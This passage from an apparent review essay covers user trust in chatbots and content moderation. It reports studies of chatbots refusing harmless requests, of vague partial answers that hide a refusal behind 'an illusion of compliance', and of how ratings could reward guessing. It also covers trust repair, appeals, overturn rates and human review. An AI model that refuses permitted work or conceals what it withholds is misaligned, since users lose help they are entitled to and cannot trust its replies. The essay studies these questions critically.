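Nobody in this experiment had their own meaning misread, either. A participant told to imagine being a humorist collecting old jokes loses nothing when a chatbot refuses, whereas the man in Tang and colleagues' interviews who mentioned feeling tired after a drink was talking about his own life. The questions were also unusually innocent, including "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", which would be absurd to refuse whatever the motive. This probably made refusals look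 worse, and motive matter less, than they would if the requests had sounded dangerous.

### The problem with a hidden refusal

Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as a deliberately vague reply that never mentions that the chatbot is holding anything back. They describe this as creating "an illusion of compliance". The person who lost a parent's texts might read the vague reply about phones and settings and conclude that the messages were gone, or that the chatbot didn't know how to recover them. After a direct refusal, they would at least have known to look elsewhere.

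Participants nevertheless rated the partial answer as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason. If people could detect the concealment, they should have rated the partial answer much lower. A company could therefore use such replies to make a chatbot seem more trustworthy while making it less honest.

The illusion may not last in a real conversation. Participants rated each reply immediately and couldn't ask a follow-up question, so they had little chance to notice what was missing. A real user would probably ask where to find the setting and get another vague reply. They might then no longer know which parts of a reply to believe, like the woman in Tang and colleagues' interviews who came to dislike gentle refusals.

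A chatbot could instead give the same general information and admit that it is leaving something out, for example, by saying "I'll keep this general, because I can't tell whose phone it is." The experiment didn't test this version, but it should keep much of the partial answer's appeal if people liked that answer because it contained something useful.

Some newer models already offer other help when they refuse a request. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and 39% supplied other useful information or guidance. The researchers didn't ask users how they felt about these replies.

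### When people prefer a false answer

In a study of a chatbot that refused some questions for lack of knowledge, people also liked replies that looked like answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 US adults the chatbot's replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. The chatbot refused none, two or four, depending on the group. Half of the answers it gave were true and half were false. Some of the groups that saw refusals also got a reason, either that the chatbot had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

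Participants rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5, giving true answers roughly 3.8, false answers roughly 3.0, and refusals without a reason about 1.2. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

Participants doubted the false answers, rating their accuracy at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the true ones, but they didn't know that the answers were wrong. It can be sensible to prefer a doubtful answer to none, since you can check it. This preference becomes dangerous when developers train chatbots on human ratings, as they often do. Nahar and colleagues point out that ratings like these would reward a chatbot for guessing. By the same logic, the ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected would reward concealed refusals.

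Giving a reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. In the groups that saw two refusals, giving reasons raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. In the groups that saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Perhaps people lose patience with a chatbot that keeps refusing, even when it gives reasons. But the experiment used only two reasons, so people who were given reasons for four refusals read each one twice, which may have made the explanations look like stock phrases.

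Individual refusals did little to change people's overall view of the chatbot. Participants' combined ratings at the end, on 13 items including whether it was trustworthy, reliable and likeable, didn't differ significantly between the groups. The exception was people who particularly dislike uncertainty, who rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher. A company that looked only at reactions to single refusals could therefore overestimate the damage to trust. However, the study used 18 impersonal questions on subjects such as health and finance, and a refusal during a personal conversation would be a harder test of trust.

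Participants rated the answers of a chatbot that sometimes said "I don't know" as no more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused. They were right, because half of the answers were false in every group, so the refusals were no sign that the chatbot was choosing its answers carefully. Testing whether people recognise real caution would require a chatbot that refuses mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

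### How a refusal can accuse the user

A chatbot that says it lacks information admits a weakness of its own, whereas a refusal on safety grounds can imply that the user has done something wrong. Li and colleagues explain this with ideas from pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Their taxonomy sorts refusals partly by the reason given, because the reason suggests who is to blame:

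- "I don't have access to phone data" puts the responsibility on the chatbot's limitations.
- "My guidelines don't allow me to discuss that" puts it on the company's rules.
- "Reading someone's private messages is wrong" puts it on the user for asking.
- "I can't help with that" gives no reason and leaves the user to guess.

Of the refusals collected, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited rules and 1% cited an inability to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

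The researchers chose harmful requests, so some of the blame was probably deserved. The same style does more harm when the chatbot has misread an innocent user. If it tells the person who wants a parent's last texts that reading private messages is wrong, it refuses to help and falsely accuses them of snooping. They can think the company is too cautious if the chatbot cites a rule, but an ethical objection gives them reason to think it has a low opinion of them.

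Expressions of concern can also sound like accusations. When a user asked how to injure someone, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged anyone with thoughts of harming others to see a mental health professional. That might be good advice for some people who send such a message, but a novelist working on a fight scene could find it more insulting than a plain refusal. Li and colleagues also found disapproval in around 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm, although these were the most sympathetic refusals overall. They worry that this disapproval could deepen the shame people in distress often already feel.

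Li and colleagues analysed only the models' replies, so their study doesn't show whether users mind the implied accusation. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues provides some evidence that they may not. Its sample wording for a refusal with a reason said that the information could enable harmful activities, which hints at suspicion. Yet participants preferred refusals with reasons to direct refusals on every measure, including how disturbed they felt (3.08 out of 7 with a reason, 3.46 without). An insinuation may bother people less than getting no reason. But these participants were playing a role, and an accusation is easier to dismiss when it is aimed at a character.

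A better test would give people with real, harmless requests the same refusal, but vary whether it blames the chatbot's limitations, the rules or the request. If blaming the chatbot's limitations hurt users least, developers still couldn't simply adopt that wording, because a chatbot that can answer would be lying if it said it couldn't. Citing the rules is honest when they are the real reason, and it doesn't require the chatbot to comment on the user's character.

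### Asking what the user means

A clarifying question avoids disguising a refusal and, if worded well, also avoids accusing the user. "Is it your own phone, or are you helping someone with theirs?" gives an innocent user an easy way to explain, while "Why do you want to know?" asks for much the same information but sounds distrustful.

The evidence that asking users for clarification increases trust is mostly indirect. The users Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to ask, but that doesn't show they would trust a chatbot more if it did. Areias and colleagues tested their system's safety instructions as a whole, so their results can't isolate the effect of asking. Nahar and colleagues didn't include requests for clarification in their experiment, though they note that real systems may make them.

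There is better evidence that a user's answer about their motive would change the chatbot's next reply. Zheng and colleagues sent nine models the same questions with no stated motive, with a harmless one and with a harmful one. When the questions sounded innocent, the models often answered in full if the motive was harmless and refused in various ways if it was harmful. The models are old now, but if newer ones behave similarly, a misread user who explained their motive honestly would often get the full answer.

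Because people can lie about their motives, asking the user is most useful where a wrong guess would do limited harm, or where the chatbot is unsure of the user's meaning rather than their honesty. The grieving woman in the invented case has no reason to lie about missing her brother. Someone who is hiding suicidal thoughts might lie, so a reassuring answer can't always be trusted.

Needless questions would also annoy people. A chatbot that asked about motives before explaining vaccines would be as irritating as one that refused. It makes sense to ask only when the answer would change the reply. One such question could be reasonable when a person asks about deleted messages, but three would probably be too many.

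### What developers tell their models to assume

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI presented the first version in 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*. The default behaviours listed there included assuming the best intentions and asking clarifying questions when necessary. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate.

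OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says that a model faced with an ambiguous request should try to cover the possible meanings, and should also ask for clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives.

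The revised Spec also warns against overconfidence in interpreting people. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse".

Using more context could prevent some false alarms, but it can also mislead a chatbot. If a user who asks how to recover deleted messages had mentioned a parent's funeral the week before, the chatbot could guess why they wanted them. If the user had described a jealous quarrel instead, the chatbot might treat the same question with suspicion, and the user wouldn't know which earlier remark had caused it.

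Much of this guidance concerns what users want, not whether they mean harm. When harm is the question, two of the Spec's five values can conflict. Faithfulness to human intent favours helping the person who asks about deleted messages, while minimising harm means considering the foreseeable consequences for whoever owns the phone. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach models what to do in difficult cases. The Spec's value of honesty does give some direction, because it includes being truthful about what the model does. A vague reply that conceals a refusal is hard to reconcile with that, however much users like it.

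Models don't necessarily follow such guidance once it is published. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, says OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec. Someone who read the Spec to predict how ChatGPT would treat an ambiguous question might therefore expect ChatGPT to follow it more closely than it does.

Anthropic also trains its Claude models on written principles, which it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. Training for good character could explain this, but most of the other models they tested, including those from other companies, also relied mainly on ethical reasons, so the constitution may not be the cause.

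## Explanations, apologies, appeals and human review after a mistake

A company's systems will misread some people, and how the company responds affects whether they trust it again. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) defines trust repair as activities meant to improve someone's beliefs about you, and make them more willing to be vulnerable to you, after they think you have let them down. A company can explain the mistake, apologise, deny doing anything wrong or promise to do better. It can also let the person appeal, so that someone looks at the decision again.

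### Apology and denial

Earlier studies disagreed about whether an apology or a denial repairs trust better. An apology confirms guilt but suggests the offender will change, while a denial leaves guilt in doubt but gives no sign of change. Kim and colleagues argued that the better response depends on whether people suspect incompetence or dishonesty.

They reason that people weigh evidence about competence and honesty differently. A single excellent performance is good evidence of skill, because an incompetent person couldn't have managed it, while a single bad one may just be an off day. But people see someone who steals once as dishonest, and a week without stealing doesn't change that, because dishonest people don't steal every week. Admitting incompetence therefore damages trust only a little, much less than admitting dishonesty does.

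To test this, the researchers asked 200 business students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. In a filmed interview, the recruiter told an applicant that people at her last firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

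When a job applicant was accused of dishonesty, students who saw her deny it rated her integrity higher, and were more willing to hire her and give her responsibilities, than students who saw her apologise. When she was accused of incompetence, apologising generally worked better. This pattern didn't appear in ratings of her competence or of willingness to take a risk on her, and the latter is the closest of the five measures to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust. In a second experiment, students later saw evidence of her guilt or innocence. Denying the accusation did more damage than apologising if she was guilty, and less if she was innocent.

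Meta usually responds to a wrongful suspension by apologising for a technical fault and denying a political motive. That combination is sensible on this evidence, but the denial will backfire if people later see what they take to be proof of bias. The experiment also concerned a stranger whom the students had no prior reason to distrust, whereas most people in a dispute with Meta already have some reason to distrust it.

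### When a machine apologises

Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, tested the same idea with software. Seventy-four students played taxi drivers choosing fares with the help of an automated aid that failed in 20% of trials. Its error messages framed each failure as a matter of competence or of integrity, and either apologised or denied responsibility. Apologies repaired trust better after competence failures than after integrity failures, as Kim and colleagues would predict. Denials had about the same effect after both. Each student experienced 80 failures, so they read the same kind of apology far more often than most people would accept from a colleague. Every group received either apologies or denials, so the experiment can't show whether an apology was better than neither.

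People seem to distinguish a machine's errors from its choices. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had people follow a virtual partner, either human or robotic, through a simulated military mission. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the danger or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the hazard as a failure of detection repaired beliefs about the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a choice repaired only beliefs about its ability. Whether the partner was human or robotic made no difference.

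Explaining a false alarm honestly is awkward. A needless crisis referral looks like an error, but it may result from a low threshold that the company chose on purpose. "Our system misunderstood you" would probably repair more trust than "we decided to risk upsetting you in case you were suicidal", even if the second is closer to the truth.

The most informative experiment on AI is by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They asked 300 people to judge an AI's identifications of either shapes or animals, some familiar and some obscure. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Before the third phase, most participants saw one of four messages from the AI: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to improve or an announcement that its model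 had been updated. The rest saw no message. The table compares each message group's trust in the third phase with that of the group that saw no message, on a seven-point scale and after adjusting for earlier trust. The figures are derived from the study's pairwise comparisons.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
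| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the update message was clearly better than saying nothing. The apology was significantly better than the denial, but its advantage over saying nothing could be due to chance, because each group had only 30 people per task.

The update message raised trust above its level in the first phase, when the AI had been equally accurate. The researchers had scripted all of the AI's answers, so there was no real update. A company that tells wronged users about its new model can therefore expect their trust to rise whether or not the model is better, and some of that rise may be overtrust.

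### How large the effects are and how long they last

Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies of trust repair by robots, with 3,763 participants. Each study included a group that received no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood said the overall effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

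Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) describes a study in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust after three errors. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. A chatbot that promised to stop suggesting hotlines would risk the same loss, since the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues audited often returned to the subject of help.

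The same paper also cites evidence that specific explanations repair trust better than generic ones, and that explanations work better with an apology. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users broadly preferred apologies that explain the mistake, although they disagreed about which kind suited a newer type of failure, such as invented facts. Compensation may work better still, as it was the most effective response in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), where a robot repeatedly wronged its human partner. Denial did poorly again in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), causing more discomfort than apology or compensation after failures of both competence and integrity. So the advice to deny charges of dishonesty, which was based on the case of a human job applicant, has little support for machines.

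None of this shows how long repaired trust lasts. Pareek and colleagues' participants finished the study in a median of 14 minutes. They had also lost nothing of their own, unlike someone who has lost a business account. An apology would be worth very little to that person unless the account was restored, so appeals matter more in moderation than the wording of an apology.

### How an appeal works

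An appeal has five steps, and it can fail at any of them.

1. The platform tells the user that it has removed a post or suspended an account. Many people never get this far, like the Reddit users who learned of a removal only from Jhaver and colleagues' survey.
2. The platform gives a reason. Sometimes the user can guess it. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, begin with Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea why Facebook had suspended his account, because it had a "real name" policy. Someone told only that they broke a rule on "account integrity" has much less to argue with.
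3. The user submits the appeal. If the form has room for an explanation, the platform can learn what the post alone didn't show, for example that a slur was a quotation.
4. A person or a program makes a second decision.
5. If the appeal succeeds, the platform restores the post or account and should also cancel any penalty. This can come too late. No Kings got its account back only after the busiest part of its protest.

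In the European Union, the Digital Services Act makes several of these steps a legal right. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including whether it used automation. This applies even when a platform hides posts secretly, the practice that makes Reddit users wonder whether they are shadowbanned. Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain free of charge. It covers both people who wrote a post and people who reported one, so someone whose report of a threat was rejected can challenge the decision. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions don't bind the platform. The smallest companies are exempt from the duties on complaints.

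The Act doesn't clearly promise that a human will read each complaint. Article 20 requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, says that complaint systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used". Verfassungsblog (2024) points out that this phrase refers to the systems, not to individual complaints, which leaves room for people to supervise a largely automated process. A user who hears that the law guarantees human review might reasonably expect a person to read their complaint.

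### Do appeals make people trust the system more?

In the best-known experiment on appeals, reported in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) compared several designs for appealing against a moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, see the system as more accountable, or feel more in control.

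*AppealMod* (2023) notes that participants in the experiment responded to a hypothetical case, and that their appeals failed whatever they wrote. The experiment therefore tested whether a chance to be heard makes up for losing, and apparently it doesn't. It can't show how appeals affect the trust of people who win, or of people who never appeal but like knowing that they could.

What the participants wrote suggests another reason for the result. Besides disputing the decision, they objected to the system's inconsistency, the use of automation and even the goal of moderating content, and a better form can't resolve those complaints. In the later study by Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, users wanted representation in the process, better communication and compassion.

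People interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) thought appeals were essential because errors are inevitable at scale. One said that efforts to improve moderation are "often orthogonal" to efforts to change how people perceive it. The value of an appeal depends on whether it restores wrongly removed posts, not on whether it feels respectful or raises trust ratings.

Platforms could test how winning an appeal affects users' trust without misleading anyone. Some reviewers are more lenient than others, so if a platform assigns appeals at random, some users will win only because they got a lenient reviewer. The platform could then compare those users' later trust with that of similar users who got a strict reviewer, to isolate the effect of the outcome.

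### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse their decisions. The share of appealed decisions that a platform reverses is its overturn rate. The people who appeal aren't a random sample, and the reviewers make mistakes too, so a high overturn rate doesn't prove that the system is usually wrong, nor does a low one prove that it works, although people often cite them as proof.

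Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 90,000 of the removals, or 9%, are mistakes. A fifth of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, which makes 18,000 appeals. Another 27,300 appeals come from 3% of the 910,000 users whose posts did break a rule. Reviewers restore 80% of the harmless posts in these appeals and, by mistake, 5% of the others. They reverse 15,765 of the 45,300 appealed decisions, an overturn rate of 35%, although only 9% of all removals were mistakes.

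The appeals process also leaves 75,600 of the 90,000 harmless posts down, nearly all because nobody appealed their removal.

If the reviewers become careless and restore only 40% of the harmless posts that reach them, the overturn rate falls to 19%. The software still makes the same number of mistakes and the reviewers correct half as many of them, yet the company could present the lower rate as progress. The rate could also rise for a good reason, for instance if clearer notices persuaded people who had broken a rule not to appeal.

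Where people have stopped appealing, the number of reversals is almost no guide to how many moderation decisions were wrong. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, cite leaked documents showing that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. They add that researchers in the region still report overzealous moderation, while ways of getting a remedy "have all but collapsed".

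To measure the error rate, careful reviewers must judge a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed. Meta attempts this for removals with its precision figure. The Act reflects the difference between error rates and reversals by requiring platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy separately from the number of reversals.

### When AI handles the appeal

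Many users suspect that software rejects their appeals as well as their posts, and signers of the petition over Meta's bans in 2026 asked for human review. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2020 experiment, many participants asked for a human in their written appeals. Meta says that people make the final decision on lost accounts. Language models have reportedly taken over more than half of Meta's review requests, but the reports don't include how many of those were appeals, so it is unclear whether the users' suspicion is correct.

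The usefulness of an automated appeal depends on what changes between the two decisions. A classifier will give the same words the same score again. A language model might change its answer, but partly by chance, as the judge in the Ash audit often did between runs. Restoring posts whenever a rerun changed the answer would bring back harmful posts along with harmless ones. An automated appeal could work better if it used a different model and took the user's explanation into account, and it might then outperform a tired reviewer who has only a few seconds to decide.

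Users would still be unable to tell which kind they got. York and McSherry want human moderators to decide all appeals promptly and users to be able to add context. A platform that can't afford this could at least tell users who or what made the second decision and what information the decision was based on.

### What human reviewers add, and when they defer

A human reviewer can recognise a local joke, look up an event that is new to the software or notice that a "threat" is a line from a song. Reviewers also make a system accountable, because people can ask them to explain their decisions. But reviewers don't always agree. In one case that reached the Oversight Board in 2024, Meta's systems had flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times. One reviewer thought it broke the rules and another thought it didn't. Specialists then decided it didn't, and the Board agreed.

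Human review can also fail less visibly, when a reviewer approves the software's verdict without really checking it. Researchers call the general tendency to defer to automated systems automation bias. Lee and See's warning about operators with several tasks and a highly reliable machine applies to reviewers with long queues, who are in much the same position.

Pareek and colleagues' experiment shows one way in which deference could develop. Participants could easily tell whether the AI had recognised a cat, but they did no better than chance at judging its answers on obscure animals and invented shapes. If the AI had just been right about a familiar item, the odds that they would accept its next answer on an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high, so a person who would otherwise have agreed half the time would agree about 62% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a system reliably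 catch obvious English slurs may come to trust it on Maghrebi Arabic, where York and McSherry cite evidence that the training data are poor. The participants weren't moderators, but a reviewer who doesn't know the language would also have to guess whether the system was right.

Reviewers who defer to the classifier can cancel most of the benefit of review. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 11,335 people as suicidal, of whom 1,350 actually were suicidal. Suppose careful reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and dismiss 95% of the false alarms. They pass on 1,215 real cases and about 500 false alarms, which raises precision from 12% to 71%. If the same reviewers approve every second flag unread and review the rest carefully, they pass on about 5,240 false alarms and precision is 20%. An outsider who knows only that humans review the flags could not tell the two cases apart.

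Careful review also has a drawback. The careful reviewers dismissed flags on 135 people who really were in danger, while those who approved half the flags unread dismissed only about 68.

A company can measure how much reviewers defer to the software by hiding its decision from them in some cases, as the researchers did with the clinicians who checked a random sample of Ash conversations. If reviewers dismiss far more cases when they can't see the flag, they are deferring to it when they can.

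### Trusted Contact

Human review is most useful before a step that an apology can't undo, such as telling someone's mother that they may be suicidal. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which it began to release on 7 May 2026, puts a person at that point. An adult ChatGPT user can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes what happens next:

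1. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish within an hour.
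4. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app. It gives the general reason and suggests checking in, but includes no quotations or transcripts.

OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* makes an unusually clear commitment that there will be no human review and no message to the contact unless the user has been warned. A user who hasn't seen a warning knows that nobody has been told, which may make it easier to keep talking.

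Human review can keep most false alarms from reaching a user's nominated contact, but the user is notified before the review takes place. If the grieving woman in the invented case had nominated her sister, a reviewer who read the conversation would probably see that she was missing her brother and would not contact her sister. But the woman would already have read that the company might contact her sister and that strangers might be reading what she wrote.

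The warning gives her a chance to object, but OpenAI describes no formal way to contest the flag before the reviewers decide. Users can remove their contact in the settings at any time. If that takes effect immediately, they could use it to stop the message. This could spare someone who had been misread from embarrassment, but it could also keep someone in real danger from getting help.

The limited message protects privacy, but a sister who receives it can't judge whether the system misread a joke, because she can't see the joke. OpenAI addresses this in its sample message by acknowledging that its systems "may not always interpret every conversation perfectly" and may not reflect how the person feels at that moment. That should help the contact ask before assuming the worst.

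Neither the announcement nor the help page gives figures for how many conversations the monitoring flags, how many of those the reviewers dismiss or how many messages turn out to be needless, and neither estimates how many cases the monitoring misses. Either a high or a low dismissal rate would be informative. If reviewers dismissed almost nothing, the monitoring might be excellent or the reviewers might be deferring to it, and OpenAI could find out which by having them also judge some unflagged conversations.

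Few of these safeguards help people who have never heard of Trusted Contact. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never been notified of the feature. A colleague who set up a new account wasn't told about it either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice version about it, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and didn't confirm that the feature existed until she insisted. OpenAI replied that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company claimed "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

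Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that the feature would ideally be offered to everyone before an emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts also said they wanted to choose somebody in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside tried the set-up and found it simple, but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up because a chatbot suggested it, since they often believe they are a burden to others. Using the feature requires trusting both OpenAI's reading of a conversation and another person's response to it, and the most isolated people may lack trust in another person's response.

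## Do people learn how reliable the system is?

An apology or the announcement of a new model can raise trust in a system that is no more accurate than before. For trust to match reliability, people have to learn how often the system is right. Most trust questionnaires can't show whether people have learned this.

### Why an average trust rating isn't enough

A trust rating of 5 out of 7 would be too high for a bad filter and too low for an excellent one. Even if researchers know the filter's accuracy, the rating doesn't show whether the person trusts its correct judgements more than its mistakes. Ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system explained 18% of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations.

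Case-by-case measures do better. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) used one called the expected calibration error. The researchers grouped an AI's answers by the confidence it reported, then compared how often the AI was right in each group with how often people believed it was. The measure is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more. If an AI is right on 60% of its "80% confident" answers and people believe it on 85% of them, the gap is 25 points.

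### Two ratios for reliance

The expected calibration error measures what people believe about the AI's answers, but not whether its advice changes their decisions. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios to measure how advice affects decisions. The person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. The ratios exclude cases where the first decision matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

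relative AI reliance = times the person switched to correct advice ÷ times the person was wrong and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct answer ÷ times the person was right and the advice was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

Suppose a content reviewer judges 200 posts before seeing the software's verdicts and disagrees with the software on 60. The software is right in 40 of those cases, and the reviewer switches to its verdict in 30, so relative AI reliance is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The reviewer is right in the other 20 but keeps the original verdict in only 8, so relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40. Following the software's advice therefore corrects 30 of the reviewer's mistakes but introduces 12 new ones.

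The reviewer ends up with 38 of the 60 disputed posts right, compared with 20 if they had ignored the software and 40 if they had always followed it. The same habits would do harm with a worse system. If the software were right in only 20 of the disputes and wrong in 40, a reviewer with the same two ratios would correct 15 mistakes and make 24 new ones.

A simpler measure counts how often people end up agreeing with correct advice, including cases where they agreed from the start. If the software was also right about 120 of the 140 undisputed posts, the reviewer ended up agreeing with 150 of 160 correct verdicts, or 94%. That looks much better than 0.75, but in 120 of those 150 cases the reviewer already agreed with the software. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they reviewed used the two ratios, while another ten used the simpler measure.

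Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 199 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Everyone saw an AI's verdict, and about half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Average trust was almost identical, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it. But people who saw the highlighting switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the others, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

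Participants were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Without highlighting, they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. These participants seem mostly to have kept their first answer whatever the AI advised, though Schemmer and colleagues credit them with recognising wrong advice. Keeping their first answer did little harm to their accuracy, because the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time.

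The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. A single score combining the two ratios could have shown no change.

These ratios suit reviewers better than speakers. Someone who makes a joke usually knows what they meant, so the first ratio would have almost no cases to count, and a filter is unlikely to persuade them that they were serious. The ratios might work for people seeking help, who can misjudge how much danger they are in. But somebody would have to decide whether the person or the system was right, and even psychologists who read the whole conversation sometimes disagree.

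### Learning from a chatbot that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents four experiments on whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

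The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the correct answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one argued for each half the time. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

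| Experiment and advisor | Participants | Told the correct answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | 103 students | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | 114 students | No | 19% | – | 16% |
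| 4: GPT-5 | 140 US adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | 123 US adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbot much more than the unhelpful one. Without that feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The unhelpful chatbot did better in the third experiment, by 48% to 38%, but that gap could easily be due to chance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations without explicit feedback, also found no learning overall.

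The percentages aren't comparable across experiments. In the first two, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about, so many would have changed their answer anyway. The third was a harder test for the chatbot because the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer.

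The 67% in the third experiment is the share of people who gave up a correct answer on the advice of a previously helpful chatbot. With feedback, relative self-reliance was 0.33 for people with the helpful chatbot and 0.79 for people with the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the scores were 0.62 and 0.52. Trusting an advisor with a perfect record was reasonable, but that trust made people worse at catching its first mistake, so a person can learn how often a system is right without learning to spot its errors.

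The pattern was similar, but the rates were lower, for one-line hints that gave an answer without an argument. People may learn that a source is usually right without building rapport with it. This matters for moderation because a removal notice is more like a hint than a conversation.

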